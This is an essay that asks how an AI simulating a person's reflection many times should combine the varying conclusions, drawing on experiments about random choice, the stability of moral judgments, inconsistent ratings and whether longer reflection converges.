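People sometimes vary their answers to the same question even when one option is plainly worse. In *Stable Randomization*, Agranov, Healy and Nielsen showed 84 students at Ohio State University the same choice 20 times on one screen and paid them for one of the 20 answers. In one question, both bets paid either $25 or $5, but the better bet had an 80% chance of paying $25 and the worse bet had a 20% chance. Students who varied their answers chose the better bet about 15.5 times out of 20, which lowered their expected payment to about $18.30, from the $21 they would have expected by choosing it every time.

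Agranov and colleagues counted a student as a mixer if they gave the same answer fewer than 18 times out of 20. They tested four kinds of choice: a better bet or a worse one, a risky bet or a sure $15, moves in a game against opponents whose past moves the students knew, and moves in games against other people in the room. Of the students, 52% mixed in all four and 17% in none. A liking for mixtures therefore seems to be a fairly stable trait, so Ana's AI might learn from her other choices whether she has it.

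Follow-up experiments tested several explanations:

- A bet might seem "due" to pay off after a run of the other one. But people mixed just as much when a single draw settled all 20 answers.
- Students might mix to please the experimenter. In an online version, the instructions said that choosing the same bet every time would be doing the researchers a favour, and people still mixed as much as before.
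- Students might not think about each answer separately. When 93 new students answered one at a time and learned after each answer whether it was the one that counted, the share who mixed in a worse bet was 41%, against 64% in the original experiment. It stayed near that level, at 45%, when they went back to answering 20 at once.

Answering one at a time did not significantly affect mixing between a risky bet and a sure amount. When students faced each question only once, over 90% picked the better bet.

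So repetition itself produces some of the variation. An AI could avoid this by telling each simulated Ana that her conclusion is the one that will count. That is true under the simplest form of the sampling rule, where the AI simulates her once and does what she says, but it would be false under the mode rule, where her conclusion is one vote in a hundred.

When one option is plainly worse, the mode rule does better than a random draw. In the question with the 80% bet, a typical mixer chose the better bet most often, but an AI that drew one of their answers at random would choose the worse bet more than a fifth of the time. The case for correcting people is much weaker when they mix between a risky bet and a sure amount. In those questions, mixers and non-mixers had about the same expected earnings, and mixers kept mixing even when the experimenters encouraged them to consider each choice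 separately.

The cautious model of deliberate randomisation can't explain all of this, because a cautious person never mixes in a plainly worse lottery. Agranov and colleagues found a reasonably good fit with a model that directly rewards spreading the probabilities, like the formula Fudenberg and others studied. They concede that this isn't a satisfying explanation, since it amounts to assuming that people like mixing.

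### Correcting one's own choices

Researchers can also test whether inconsistent answers are mistakes by showing them to the person who gave them. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) first offered 110 people a set of rules for choosing between lotteries. Anyone who adopted a rule agreed to let it make a choice for them. The participants then made choices where the rules were easy to break. Finally, they saw each rule they had adopted next to the choices that broke it, and could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or change nothing.

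Three of the six rules matter most here. Consistency requires that someone who chooses p over q once will always choose p over q. Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires that someone who chooses p from a list of three still chooses it when one of the others is removed. Independence requires that mixing both options with the same lottery, in the same proportion, never changes the choice.

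| | Consistency | Irrelevant alternatives | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopted the rule | 85% | 83% | 83% |
| Broke it after adopting it | 46% | 38% | 75% |
| Violations where they changed the choices | 79% | 78% | 34% |
| Violations where they dropped the rule | 0% | 2% | 16% |
| Violations they left alone | 13% | 19% | 47% |

In the few remaining cases, people did both or made changes that still broke the rule. Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the opposite of each rule to check that people weren't agreeing to everything. Only 5% adopted the opposite of consistency.

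The consistency results are the best experimental support for the error view, and so for the mode rule when there are two options. Most people who noticed they had chosen both ways thought one choice was wrong. But the results for irrelevant alternatives count against the mode rule when there are three options. Under that rule, the hospital wins Ana's vote if the school is on the list but loses to the forest if it isn't, and most of these people would have corrected such a reversal in their own choices. The averaging rule avoids the reversal as long as the scores stay fixed.

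Independence is also a problem for the averaging rule, because Harsanyi's theorem assumes expected utility, which requires independence. Someone who would rather toss a coin than take either option for certain violates it. People wanted to obey independence in the abstract, but when they saw that their choices violated it, they kept those choices more often than they corrected them.

The two bodies of evidence are hard to reconcile. In one experiment, most people who varied their answers said they had meant to, while in another, most such people went back and removed the inconsistency. This may be partly because Nielsen and Rehbeck gave people no way to express a preference for mixtures, which they say their experiment can't detect. The procedure may also teach people what to say. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) notes that the few experiments of this type all involve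 some "education" or "preaching".

An online follow-up with 500 people gives some grounds for this worry. It tested only the independence rule, and it also scored people on puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. People with below-average scores changed their choices to fit the rule in 36% of cases and dropped the rule in 17%. For people with above-average scores, the figures were 27% and 30%. If people changed their choices mainly because they understood the rule better, one would expect those with higher scores to do so more often.

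An AI could still use the method by showing Ana two of her own conflicting conclusions, with the reasons for each, and asking whether she thinks one of them is a mistake. It should let her answer that neither is.

### Who should get the kidney

Ana's bequest is a moral choice, unlike a choice between gambles. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants judged 60 pairs of patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, and the researchers disguised them by shuffling the order of the patients' details and which patient appeared on the left.

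Three of the six pairs were easy, and the other three set one consideration against another. In one of these, patient A would gain 25 years of life and could work 10 hours a week afterwards, while patient B would gain 20 years, could work 30 hours a week and had waited two years longer. The patients also differed in weight and in how many elderly relatives depended on them. Participants chose patient A 63% of the time.

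Boerstler and colleagues measured response stability, the share of repetitions of one question on which a person gives their most frequent answer. Someone who always gives the same answer scores 100%, while someone who tosses a coin each time would score about 59% on average over 20 repetitions, because one side usually comes up more often than the other.

In the larger study, which analysed 52 people, average stability was at least 99% for each easy pair and between 86% and 88% for the controversial ones. The smaller study analysed 19 people and found somewhat higher stability on its harder pairs. Boerstler and colleagues estimate that overall, people changed their answers in controversial cases around 10% to 18% of the time. They cite an earlier finding by Paul Rehren and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong that 8% to 20% of people changed their answer to dilemmas about sacrificing some people to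 save others.

Careless clicking doesn't explain the changes. In the larger study, participants had to confirm each choice, and they went back less than 2% of the time. Their answers were less stable when the two patients scored similarly on a model of the participant's own priorities. Participants also took longer to give an answer that differed from their usual one, with a median of 8 seconds compared with 6.

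The drift diffusion model predicts slower and less stable answers on close calls, so this evidence fits the error view better than the gambling experiments do. If a person gives their usual answer 86% of the time and the repetitions are independent, a majority of three answers matches it about 95% of the time. The AI could then find someone's usual answer with very few repetitions, and the mode rule would take little computation to follow.

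But a person's usual answer isn't necessarily their best one. If people spent the extra two seconds thinking harder about the patients, an AI that followed the majority would discard the more careful judgments. The study can't settle this, because nobody knows the right answer.

Another explanation Boerstler and colleagues mention is that people are indifferent when two patients seem equally deserving. Their answers would then vary even though their policy stayed the same. But the patients themselves aren't indifferent, as Boerstler and colleagues point out. A random draw has some merit here, since it gives both patients a chance and is no worse by the standards of the person deciding.

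The averages also hide large differences between people. Only five of the 52 gave the same answer every time on all six pairs, and some people answered the controversial pairs almost at random. Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' choices across all possible pairs of patients. Models of the same person from different sessions agreed 80% of the time, and models of different people 73%. Some of the disagreement comes from errors in fitting the models, since session models still agreed only 89% of the time when the researchers generated the answers from a fixed rule. Even allowing for these errors, people seem to agree with themselves only a little more than with strangers.

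Ana's runs vary far more than these participants' answers. When the choice is only between the hospital and the forest, 60% of her runs favour the forest, which is close to the 50% expected from coin tosses. If her answers to a simple question split this way, the AI would have little reason to say that she had a usual answer.

### Four patterns of change

The kidney studies were small, and many people dropped out. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) used a similar design with 404 people who completed three to five sessions. Participants changed their answers to repeated pairs about 6% to 20% of the time on average, and most often when several considerations conflicted.

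Keswani and colleagues also estimated how much weight each person gave each detail in each session. They then grouped people by whether their answers were stable and whether their fitted models were stable.

| Answers | Fitted models | People | What happened over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Started with a simple approach and relied more and more on the most important details |
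| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Started by using more details, then simplified |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Used many details throughout, with little change in approach |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Used many details and changed their weights considerably |

The group sizes are weak evidence of how common instability is. The researchers set the cutoffs at the median, so about half the participants had to count as unstable, however stable people were in general. The differences in how participants changed are more useful.

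People who simplified may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case the AI should follow their latest answers. Or they may have become tired and stopped reading the details, in which case it should follow their earlier answers. None of the four rules handles this well, because they all ignore the order of the answers. Ana's runs have no order, but each run contains a long deliberation that could end in either insight or fatigue.

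The averaging rule looks promising for people whose answers varied while their priorities stayed the same. The AI can estimate those priorities from many choices and use them to decide each case, which smooths out variation on close calls. When the priorities themselves shift between sessions, an average may describe a point of view that the person never held. Keswani and colleagues suggest that such people may need more practice with the question, or may judge each case individually. Either way, it seems better to follow the agreement rule and ask them than to calculate on their behalf.

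Instability also made people harder to predict. Models trained on one person's choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the group that was unstable on both measures than for the group that was stable on both. For a language model trained on everybody's choices, the gap was 5 points. Some of this error is unavoidable. If someone gives the same answer to a question 80% of the time, a program that always predicts one answer can't be right more than 80% of the time.

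For the most unstable group, the personal models usually became less accurate as more time passed after training. An AI that learned Ana's priorities in January and acted on them in December might simulate her reflection from a poor starting point.

Choices alone can't show why someone changed their answer. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 people about the same kind of decision. Four of them changed an opinion during the conversation. Six expressed doubt or a lack of confidence, and some said that more information about the patients might change their decision. These changes and doubts would look like noise in a table of answers, but the interviews suggest that people were thinking the decision through. This is a reason for the AI to keep the arguments from each simulated deliberation, not just its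 conclusion.

### Answers with no opinion behind them

Sometimes people may also give different answers because they have no preference. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave almost unrelated answers when asked the same political question months apart. Researchers use the term "non-attitudes" for responses from people who have no opinion but answer anyway to be helpful or to avoid looking ignorant.

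*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes non-attitudes from constructed preferences, which people form when asked a question. Constructed preferences rest on real considerations but depend on which ones come to mind. For example, people may choose differently when a treatment is described as having a 90% survival rate than when it is described as having a 10% mortality rate, although the facts are the same. The political scientist John Zaller argues that people hold many conflicting considerations about a political issue and answer from the few that are prominent at that moment. On his account, each answer is a bit like a very short run of a simulated deliberation.

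Ghafouri and colleagues looked for non-attitudes and constructed preferences in people's ratings of chatbot conversations. In a dataset called PRISM, they found 44 cases in which the same person had rated an identical exchange at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They judged 57% of these to be non-attitudes, 32% to be constructed preferences, and most of the rest to be errors in carrying out the task. In the most extreme case, someone rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In another case, someone gave 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether a celebrity was a good role model. The answer could seem balanced or evasive.

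These percentages describe only cases that were already inconsistent, so they don't mean that 57% of all ratings are empty. The classification also depends on the researchers' view of what a person could reasonably care about; someone might, for example, have had a reason to dislike a cheerful greeting that morning.

The four rules treat a non-attitude as a preference. The mean of 10, 50 and 100 is about 53, but there is no reason to think the person found the greeting moderately good. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend leaving such ratings out or giving them less weight. In Ana's case, the agreement rule comes closest to this if the AI lets a run end with "I have no view".

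An AI might not detect the problem from the conclusions alone. If each of Ana's runs picked one of the three projects at random, about 17% of batches of 100 runs would still split at least as unevenly as 40, 35 and 25. The scores in her table are more informative, because random guessing wouldn't put the school at 70 or above every time. An AI that stores the scores can see that she has a view about the school even if she has no settled favourite.

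Constructed preferences are easier to defend. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that if someone chooses A over B in 75% of contexts, it can be reasonable to treat this as a weak preference for A. Sampling and averaging both preserve that information. But answers can also depend on something that shouldn't matter. In a second dataset, PluriHarms, one person rated a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor at 100 for harm and an equivalent request in different technical language at 0. Across pairs of requests with the same meaning, 17% of people's ratings differed by more than 30 points. An AI could test for this by giving two groups of Ana's runs the same arguments in different words. If the wording changed the conclusions, the AI shouldn't count the difference as part of what she wants.

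Inconsistency didn't average out in these data either. The more consistent half of the PluriHarms raters scored requests 13 points more harmful, on average, than the less consistent half. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful changed for 18.6% of the requests. This is a problem for both the mode rule and the averaging rule, which rely on careless answers roughly cancelling out.

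The consistent raters weren't necessarily right. A harsh rater who scores nearly every request close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, and so can look careful without being careful. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering raters in this way would produce better chatbots. Discarding runs that seem unreliable can likewise change the result for Ana's AI, so it needs a reason for discarding them that doesn't depend on what they concluded.

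### Seconds of thought, days apart

Unlike Ana in her simulated runs, none of these people went away to read about a subject, such as organ transplants, and came back with a considered view. People in the gambling experiments typically spent 10 seconds on a hard gamble the first time they saw it, and those allocating kidneys often spent about 6 seconds on a pair of patients. The gambling experiments took an hour or two at most, and the kidney studies lasted about two weeks.

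The experiments also deliberately kept the information fixed to measure how much people's answers vary when nothing relevant has changed. Extrapolation, by contrast, is meant to change what people know. Someone who wavers between two patients after 6 seconds might settle on one after learning how doctors estimate survival, or might find new reasons for choosing each, and the stability of their answers to the quick question doesn't predict which will happen.

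The stakes were also different. The kidney patients were imaginary, the participants weren't doctors, and most of the gambles were worth a few dollars. People may be more careful when the patients are real. Agranov and Ortoleva's experiment with larger prizes is only weak evidence that they aren't, since 26 students choosing between lotteries is very different from a woman giving away her inheritance.

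Finally, a person who is asked the same question ten times can remember their earlier answers. Researchers shuffle the details to make the repetition harder to notice, but some participants may still recognise a pair of patients and repeat what they said before. Each of Ana's runs starts from the same moment with no memory of the others, so they might disagree more than her answers would if the AI asked her in person every day for a fortnight.

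## Would longer reflection bring the runs together?

All of Ana's runs start from the same moment in her life, so at first they agree completely. They diverge only as the simulated Anas read, argue and change mood in different ways. If the AI let the runs continue ten times as long, they might converge again, stay as far apart as they were or diverge further.

In Fred's case, the effect of reflection depends on the question. Every version of him asks for box B once he is told where the diamond is. But if Fred were educated about AI for years, Yudkowsky expects that different versions of him would write different AIs. None of them had any opinion about the code before that education, so here reflection would create the spread.

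### Reasons to expect agreement

Some of the disagreement between runs is about facts, and more research should reduce it. Suppose the hospital would treat 3,000 patients a year, and Ana would fund it if it treated more than 2,500. Each run estimates the number by asking nearby clinics, whose answers are typically off by 1,000 in either direction. A run that averages four answers is typically off by 500, so about 16% of runs wrongly reject the hospital. With 100 answers the typical error is 100, and almost no run rejects it. This works as long as the clinics' errors are independent and cancel out on average.

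The economist Charles Plott proposed in 1996 that preferences behave similarly. According to his discovered preference hypothesis, people respond impulsively and erratically to unfamiliar choices, but have stable underlying preferences that they discover through practice, incentives and feedback. If Plott is right, the AI should let each simulated Ana fund a few dozen imaginary projects and see how they turn out before she decides about the real one.

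The philosopher Michael Smith went much further in his 1994 book *The Moral Problem*, claiming that all fully rational agents would want the same things. Someone who reflects well tries to make their desires fit their beliefs about what is desirable, so when an argument changes the belief, the desire should change too. Smith expected people to become better at critical thinking and give up claims that no good argument supports. In the limit, they would all have the same beliefs about what is desirable, and therefore the same desires. If Smith is right, a hundred versions of Ana would also want the same things once they were fully rational.

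In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) calls his own argument a failure. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, who each study the other's premises carefully and find grounds for rejecting them. Shinger ends up a utilitarian and Shcanlon a contractualist. We could say that one of them reasoned badly only if we knew which premises deserve belief. The obvious test is whether the premises lead to the truth about what is desirable, but Smith had hoped to define that truth by what good reasoners agree on. In his earlier book he blamed such disagreements on group-think or intellectual arrogance, but he now accepts that he couldn't identify either without assuming the answer.

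Smith now argues from what it is to be an agent and concludes that all reflective agents have the same moral obligations. Even if his argument succeeds, it may not help decide the bequest, because Ana can presumably fund any of the three projects without wronging anyone.

Smith's evidence was that moral argument tends to produce agreement. In *Do the desires of rational agents converge?* (1999), David Sobel had already replied that much of this agreement came from mistaken arguments, or from persuading people who were in no position to object. Often the two sides already shared a moral vocabulary and education. Smith would need cases in which radically different cultures came to agree because of facts and logic.

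This objection is weaker for Ana, whose runs share a vocabulary, an upbringing and a brain. Sobel grants that argument can help people who already agree to see that they do. Ana's runs therefore have a better chance of converging than Shinger and Shcanlon, and might converge even if Smith was wrong about rational agents in general.

The runs could also agree on something too general to be useful. In Sobel's example, two people may both want to listen to music without both wanting to hear the Rolling Stones' *Exile on Main Street* very loud. All hundred runs might conclude that the money should benefit the village but disagree about how to use it.

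Personal ideals are another obstacle. Sobel borrows a distinction between tastes and ideals from the philosopher Allan Gibbard. People are happy to indulge their tastes, whatever those turn out to be, but they want to live up to their ideals even in situations where they would have lost the desire to. Some ideals are choices about what kind of person to be, and the people who hold them don't think rationality requires them. If Ana becomes a committed protector of wild places in one run and of the sick in another, neither version of her has to be making a mistake that more reasoning would correct. Sobel points out that Smith is right only if full rationality would eliminate ideals of this kind.

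### Can one mind compare every life?

Full-information accounts define a person's good as what they would want for themselves if they knew everything about the lives open to them. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that this approach is unworkable. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* explains that the argument rests on the claims that people can judge some lives only by living them and that living one life can leave a person unable to experience another without bias. For example, someone who has spent forty years in a silent monastery may never understand why a gambler enjoys casinos.

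One way round this is for the idealised person to live each life in turn, forget it before starting the next, and recover all the memories at the end. Sobel objects that suddenly remembering a life from a very different point of view may be quite unlike living it. The process might also drive the person mad.

Sobel still thinks there is a good reason to consult better-informed desires. In *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009), Sobel compares consulting them to a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The taster cleans their palate between flavours and is equally hungry for each. The tester changes the order, in case a trace of toothpaste spoils the first flavour. These precautions let the taster learn what each flavour is really like, without assuming that any flavour is the right answer. On this view, if the order of the arguments affects Ana's conclusion, the AI should treat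 that as a distortion and control for it.

In a review of a 1995 article by the philosopher Connie Rosati, Norlin (1995) contrasts choosing an ice cream flavour with choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of "resolute obtuseness". Tasting ice cream doesn't change who the taster is, but each of these lives requires sensibilities that the other would stifle. Rosati argues that an adviser who could fully appreciate both lives would be too changeable to have a personality of their own on which to base a preference. Norlin thinks this shows only that such an adviser is hard to imagine, so one may still be possible.

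If one simulated Ana spends a year on hospital wards and another spends a year with foresters, they may come to care about different things. A longer simulation could also give each of them the other's year, but the first year would already have changed her values, and nothing would reset them before the second.

Longer reflection could make the runs agree on preferences that don't matter to Ana. *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (Fumagalli, 2025) quotes Don Loeb's 1995 objection that a fully informed version of a person would be so different that it is hard to see why that version's wishes should bear on the person's good. Rosati similarly argues that people need not care what their ideal adviser wants. In Norlin's illustration, someone who hates chocolate doesn't have to order chocolate pie just because an imaginary chocolate-loving self would want it.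 In Yudkowsky's terms, the AI might reduce spread only by increasing distance.

Several replies try to save the idea by requiring less of the adviser. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* proposes a parliament of many versions of the person, extrapolated from different starting times and along different paths, who vote and trade. No member has to live every life, so none needs amnesia, but each may misjudge the lives they haven't lived. The parliament also produces a result without reducing the disagreement among its members, and that result still depends on the voting rule.

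A commenter on that article doubts that living a life is the best way to judge it. A heroin addict may think heroin is wonderful, but most people wouldn't want an AI to take that as a reason to give them heroin. The commenter would rather have a person use their current values to judge a description of each possible experience. If the simulated Ana only reads about the wards and the forest, she also has less chance to become someone else. But she may miss what she could learn only by being there.

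Norlin and Fumagalli both suggest using less information. Norlin thinks Rosati might accept an account based on everything a person is capable of knowing. Fumagalli rejects fully idealised preferences as untenably extreme and defends preferences that people can form from accurate information and careful judgment. How much information they need can vary with the person and the choice. For Ana, this might mean a few months of research. She would recognise the result as her own, but the AI would have to accept whatever spread remained among the runs at the end.

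Ana's present values might also help the AI decide which reflections count. Beaulieu's *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* answers Rosati by treating personal ideals as part of a person's motivational system. If Ana already hopes to become a more patient person, the AI could give more weight to runs in which she does. This narrows the spread only where her ideals are clear, and she may have no ideal that favours patients over trees.

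### Which book comes first

Carlsmith gives a more everyday example of how values form. You meet Suzy, who loves the Stoics and cryptocurrency and is about to start a medical residency. You move to Delaware with her, read Seneca and start spending time with libertarians. If you had met someone else, you might now have other values. Carlsmith thinks idealised reflection could also lead to different values, even if every version of you eventually reads the same books and has the same experiences.

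He also imagines a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, although it contains no falsehoods or direct logical errors. An altruist who learns of this effect may see it as brainwashing, but would see it as an insight after reading the novel. If Ana read the novel early in a run, she might read everything after it as an egoist.

Order might not matter to a being who could see every implication of its beliefs at once, but MacIver (2014) points out that people can't. Questions take time to ask, and someone's preferences may change between questions. Making the simulated Ana a faster and better reasoner would remove some of these effects. But she can't work out from logic alone how to weigh patients against wildlife, so she could still settle that conflict differently in different runs.

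The AI can't solve this by asking each run whether its reflection went well. Carlsmith notes that someone who ends up with certain values will easily approve of the process that produced them. An Ana who has become devoted to the hospital may be grateful that she visited the wards first, and an Ana who defends the forest may be just as grateful for her walks.

Carlsmith allows that reflection might converge anyway, but he guesses that there would be "a fair amount of sensitivity to initial conditions". Selves who disagree could still agree on what to reject. For example, people who can't settle on a voting procedure may all refuse one under which everybody loses horribly. Carlsmith adds that a world built by any of his idealised selves might be better, by his own standards, than one he would build now without further thought.

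### A model with two settings

Suppose Ana hears two arguments for the forest and two for the hospital. Each argument moves her one point towards the side it supports, or half a point if she already leans the other way. If she hears the forest arguments first, they move her two points towards the forest, and the hospital arguments then move her one point back, so she ends up one point towards the forest. If she hears the same four arguments with the hospital ones first, she ends up one point towards the hospital.

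In a model of long reflection, arguments keep arriving at random, each with a 60% chance of supporting the forest and a 40% chance of supporting the hospital. When the simulated Ana has no leaning, she accepts any argument. Otherwise, she always accepts an argument for her own side and accepts one for the other side with probability q. Each argument she accepts moves her one point toward the side it supports.

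After three arguments, about 34% of runs lean towards the hospital, whether q is 0.9 or 0.5. In the long run, the two settings are very different:

| | q = 0.9 | q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the next argument moves a hospital run towards the forest | 54% | 30% |
| Chance that it moves that run further towards the hospital | 40% | 40% |
| Chance that a run ten points towards the hospital ever gets back to neutral | 100% | 5.6% |
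| Runs that end up with the forest for good | 100% | 80% |
| Runs that end up with the hospital for good | 0% | 20% |

When q is 0.9, a simulated Ana who favours the hospital still accepts more arguments for the forest than for the hospital, because there are more of them. She therefore eventually switches to the forest in every run. She moves toward the forest by 0.14 points per argument on average, so if she starts ten points on the hospital side of neutral, she needs about 71 arguments to reach it.

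When q is 0.5, she accepts about 30 forest arguments and 40 hospital arguments out of every 100 she hears. So longer reflection moves her further from the forest, by about 10 points per 100 arguments. She becomes increasingly certain in the runs on both sides, and the runs still disagree.

The 80% figure comes from a standard result about random walks. If each step is more likely to lead away from neutral than towards it, the chance of ever getting back from one point away is the smaller probability divided by the larger. For a forest run this is 0.2/0.6, or one third, and for a hospital run it is 0.3/0.4, or three quarters. A run at neutral therefore has these prospects:

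- Leave for the forest and never return: 0.6 × 2/3 = 40%
- Leave for the hospital and never return: 0.4 × 1/4 = 10%
- Come back to neutral and start again: 50%

Since the runs that come back face the same odds again, the forest ends up with four times as many as the hospital.

All the runs converge if 0.6q is greater than 0.4, so q must be above two thirds. If 90% of the arguments favoured the forest, any q above one ninth would be enough. But if the arguments were evenly balanced, even a slight bias towards her own side would eventually split the runs for good. So on this model, longer reflection brings the runs together on easy questions and is least likely to do so on close ones.

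The opening arguments can also reverse the majority. Suppose q is 0.5 and the AI gives every run the same briefing, which happens to begin with three arguments for the hospital. Only 42% of runs ever get back to neutral, and 80% of those go on to the forest, so the forest's final share falls from 80% to 34%. If q is 0.9, the briefing doesn't change the final shares.

Whether the AI should raise q depends on why it is low. If Ana rejects arguments out of stubbornness, she would probably want the AI to raise it, which it could do by asking her to reconsider each argument she had rejected. But a low q may also reflect a change in what she cares about. After a year with patients, she may understand an argument about rare birds perfectly and still be less moved by it. If the AI corrected that as a bias, it would be deciding in advance how much birds should matter to her.

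### Does thinking longer make people more consistent?

A good test would be to ask people the same question several times, give half of them information and time to think, and then ask everyone several times again. If reflection reduces variability, the half who reflected should become more consistent than the other half. Experiments like this seem scarce, and most of the evidence comes from tests of only part of the process.

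In a 2001 study, the economist John Hey asked people to make the same hundred choices between gambles on five different days. Repetition made the answers less variable for some people but not for all. Some people's answers also kept varying despite repetition in Agranov and Ortoleva's experiment and in the kidney studies. These results count against a strong version of Plott's hypothesis, in which practice alone leads everyone to stable preferences.

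Feedback may matter more than thought. Gijs van de Kuilen and Peter Wakker reported in 2006 that people's choices between gambles moved towards expected utility theory when they saw the result after each choice, but not when they could only think. However, someone could obey the theory and still give different answers over time, by changing from one consistent set of preferences to another every week. Ana also can't get real feedback on a bequest before she makes it, and what she could learn from a simulated hospital is limited by the quality of the simulator.

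When Nielsen and Rehbeck showed people their conflicting answers to the same question, most corrected them at once. But matching two answers on a screen is easier than making the same choice again a month later, and the experiment didn't test whether the corrections lasted.

The political scientist James Fishkin developed deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens reads balanced briefings, discusses an issue in small groups and questions experts. Researchers compare the participants' opinions before and after, and the average opinion often shifts.

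A shift in a group's opinion doesn't show that its members have become more consistent. Suppose support for a policy rises from 50% to 70%. This could mean that 70% of people have firmly decided to support it and the rest to oppose it, in which case everyone will give the same answer next time. But the poll would look the same if each person now said yes with a probability of 70%, and then about 42% of them would give a different answer when asked again.

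Deliberation may also help people agree about what an issue involves, even if they still disagree about what to do. Christian List and colleagues found in 2013 that deliberative polls tended to bring participants closer to ranking policies along a shared line, such as from left to right. When everyone's rankings fit such a line, majority preferences don't form a cycle. Ana's runs already fit one, with the school between the hospital and the forest, but they still end with three different favourites.

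### More time under each rule

To measure whether Ana's runs are converging, the AI could shuffle the order of the arguments, record the runs' conclusions at several points and compare the spread. In the model with q at 0.9, a run leans towards the hospital for only about 12 arguments in total, on average, however long it goes on. After a few hundred arguments, almost no runs would still favour the hospital, compared with about a fifth if q were 0.5.

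If the runs are converging, the AI should keep simulating for as long as its resources allow, because all four rules will eventually lead to the same action. Stopping early would matter most under the sampling rule. After three arguments in the model, the AI would have a 34% chance of drawing a run that favors the hospital, though that run would have switched to the forest with further reflection. The mode rule would probably already select the forest.

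If the runs have split permanently, a longer simulation won't fix the mode rule. The AI could still find a large, stable majority for the hospital that existed only because of the opening briefing. The sampling rule has a related weakness, because whoever chooses the order of the arguments also sets the odds of each outcome. Shuffling the arguments avoids favouring one side, though Ana would never have met them in a perfectly random order in real life.

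Under the averaging rule, the result could depend on when the AI stops the runs. In the hospital and forest runs, the simulated person may become less willing to compromise as they grow more certain. If the score they gave the school fell from 70 to 10 in both runs, the forest would overtake the school. The AI would have to decide whether the later scores reflected deeper understanding or just entrenchment.

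Under the agreement rule, the AI would wait for a consensus that never comes, unless it also looks for options that both sides can accept or both can reject. The AI can fund the school if it still scores 70 in the entrenched runs. Otherwise, it can rule out the rubbish tip and ask Ana about the rest.

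## Does the spread come from the person or from the simulator?

Ana's table would look the same whether she is really divided or the simulator is just bad at imitating her.

### Splitting the variance

Consider only the choice between the forest and the hospital. Let c stand for the circumstances of one deliberation, such as Ana's mood and the order of the arguments, and let h(c) be the number of points by which the real Ana would then prefer the forest. Her average margin is m. A simulator that gets this average right might still produce

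Y = m + b(h(c) − m) + e

where b is how strongly the simulated Ana reacts to circumstances compared with the real one, and e is random error from the program. If e is unrelated to the circumstances, the variance across runs is

Var(Y) = b² × Var(h) + Var(e)

The first term comes from Ana and the second from the program. Suppose that her margin averages 5 points and follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20, which is a variance of 400. She then prefers the forest in 60% of deliberations. Three faulty simulators would give these results:

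| | Variance from Ana | Variance from the program | Total | Runs that favour the forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect simulator | 400 | 0 | 400 | 60% |
| Noisy (b = 1) | 400 | 1,200 | 1,600 | 55% |
| Flat (b = 0.1) | 4 | 0 | 4 | 99% |
| Half-strength (b = 0.5) | 100 | 300 | 400 | 60% |

The noisy simulator makes Ana look more torn than she is. If she preferred the forest in 95% of real deliberations, the same noise would cut the figure to about 79%, and an AI following the agreement rule would wait unnecessarily. The flat simulator is more dangerous because it makes a closely divided preference look nearly unanimous, so the AI would fund the forest without asking her. The half-strength simulator has exactly the right total variance, but three quarters of it comes from the program. Reading the runs that favor hospitals would therefore teach the AI little about what draws Ana to them.

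Variation from Ana is evidence about what she wants, or whether she has a settled wish, so the AI may have reason to preserve it with a random draw or to ask her about it. Variation from the simulator is measurement error, and Ana gains nothing from a lottery whose odds reflect that error. The AI should reduce it by improving the simulator or averaging over many runs in the same circumstances, though averaging removes only the random error e and can't correct the bias b.

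The AI can measure part of the program's share by changing things Ana would never notice, such as the layout of the instructions. But only data from Ana could separate b from Var(h). If 100 points of variance come from changing the circumstances, the real Ana might have a variance of 100 that the simulator copies perfectly, or a variance of 400 that it copies at half strength.

### A thousand people and their simulations

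The best-known attempt to simulate particular people with a language model began in 2024. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI voice interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. They gave a language model each transcript, told it to imitate the person interviewed, and asked it questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. The participants answered the same questions themselves, and again two weeks later.

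In the first version, the simulations matched people's answers 85% as well as people matched their own. Park and colleagues have since repeated the work with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5:

| Source of the predicted answers | Accuracy | Share of the two-week retest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 44% |
| The sample's most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% | 75% |
| Simulation from demographic details | 60.4% | 76% |
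| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Simulation from the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The same person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

The best simulation's ratio of 92% is less impressive than it sounds, because giving everybody the most common answer already achieves 75%. The simulation closes about two thirds of the gap between 75% and 100%.

The simulations did worse on economic games, in which people decided, for example, how much money to share with someone else. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulation with the most information missed people's choices by 0.29 on average. Guessing the average choice for every person missed by 0.28, and people's own choices differed from their earlier ones by 0.21. A bequest may be more like these games than like a survey about attitudes.

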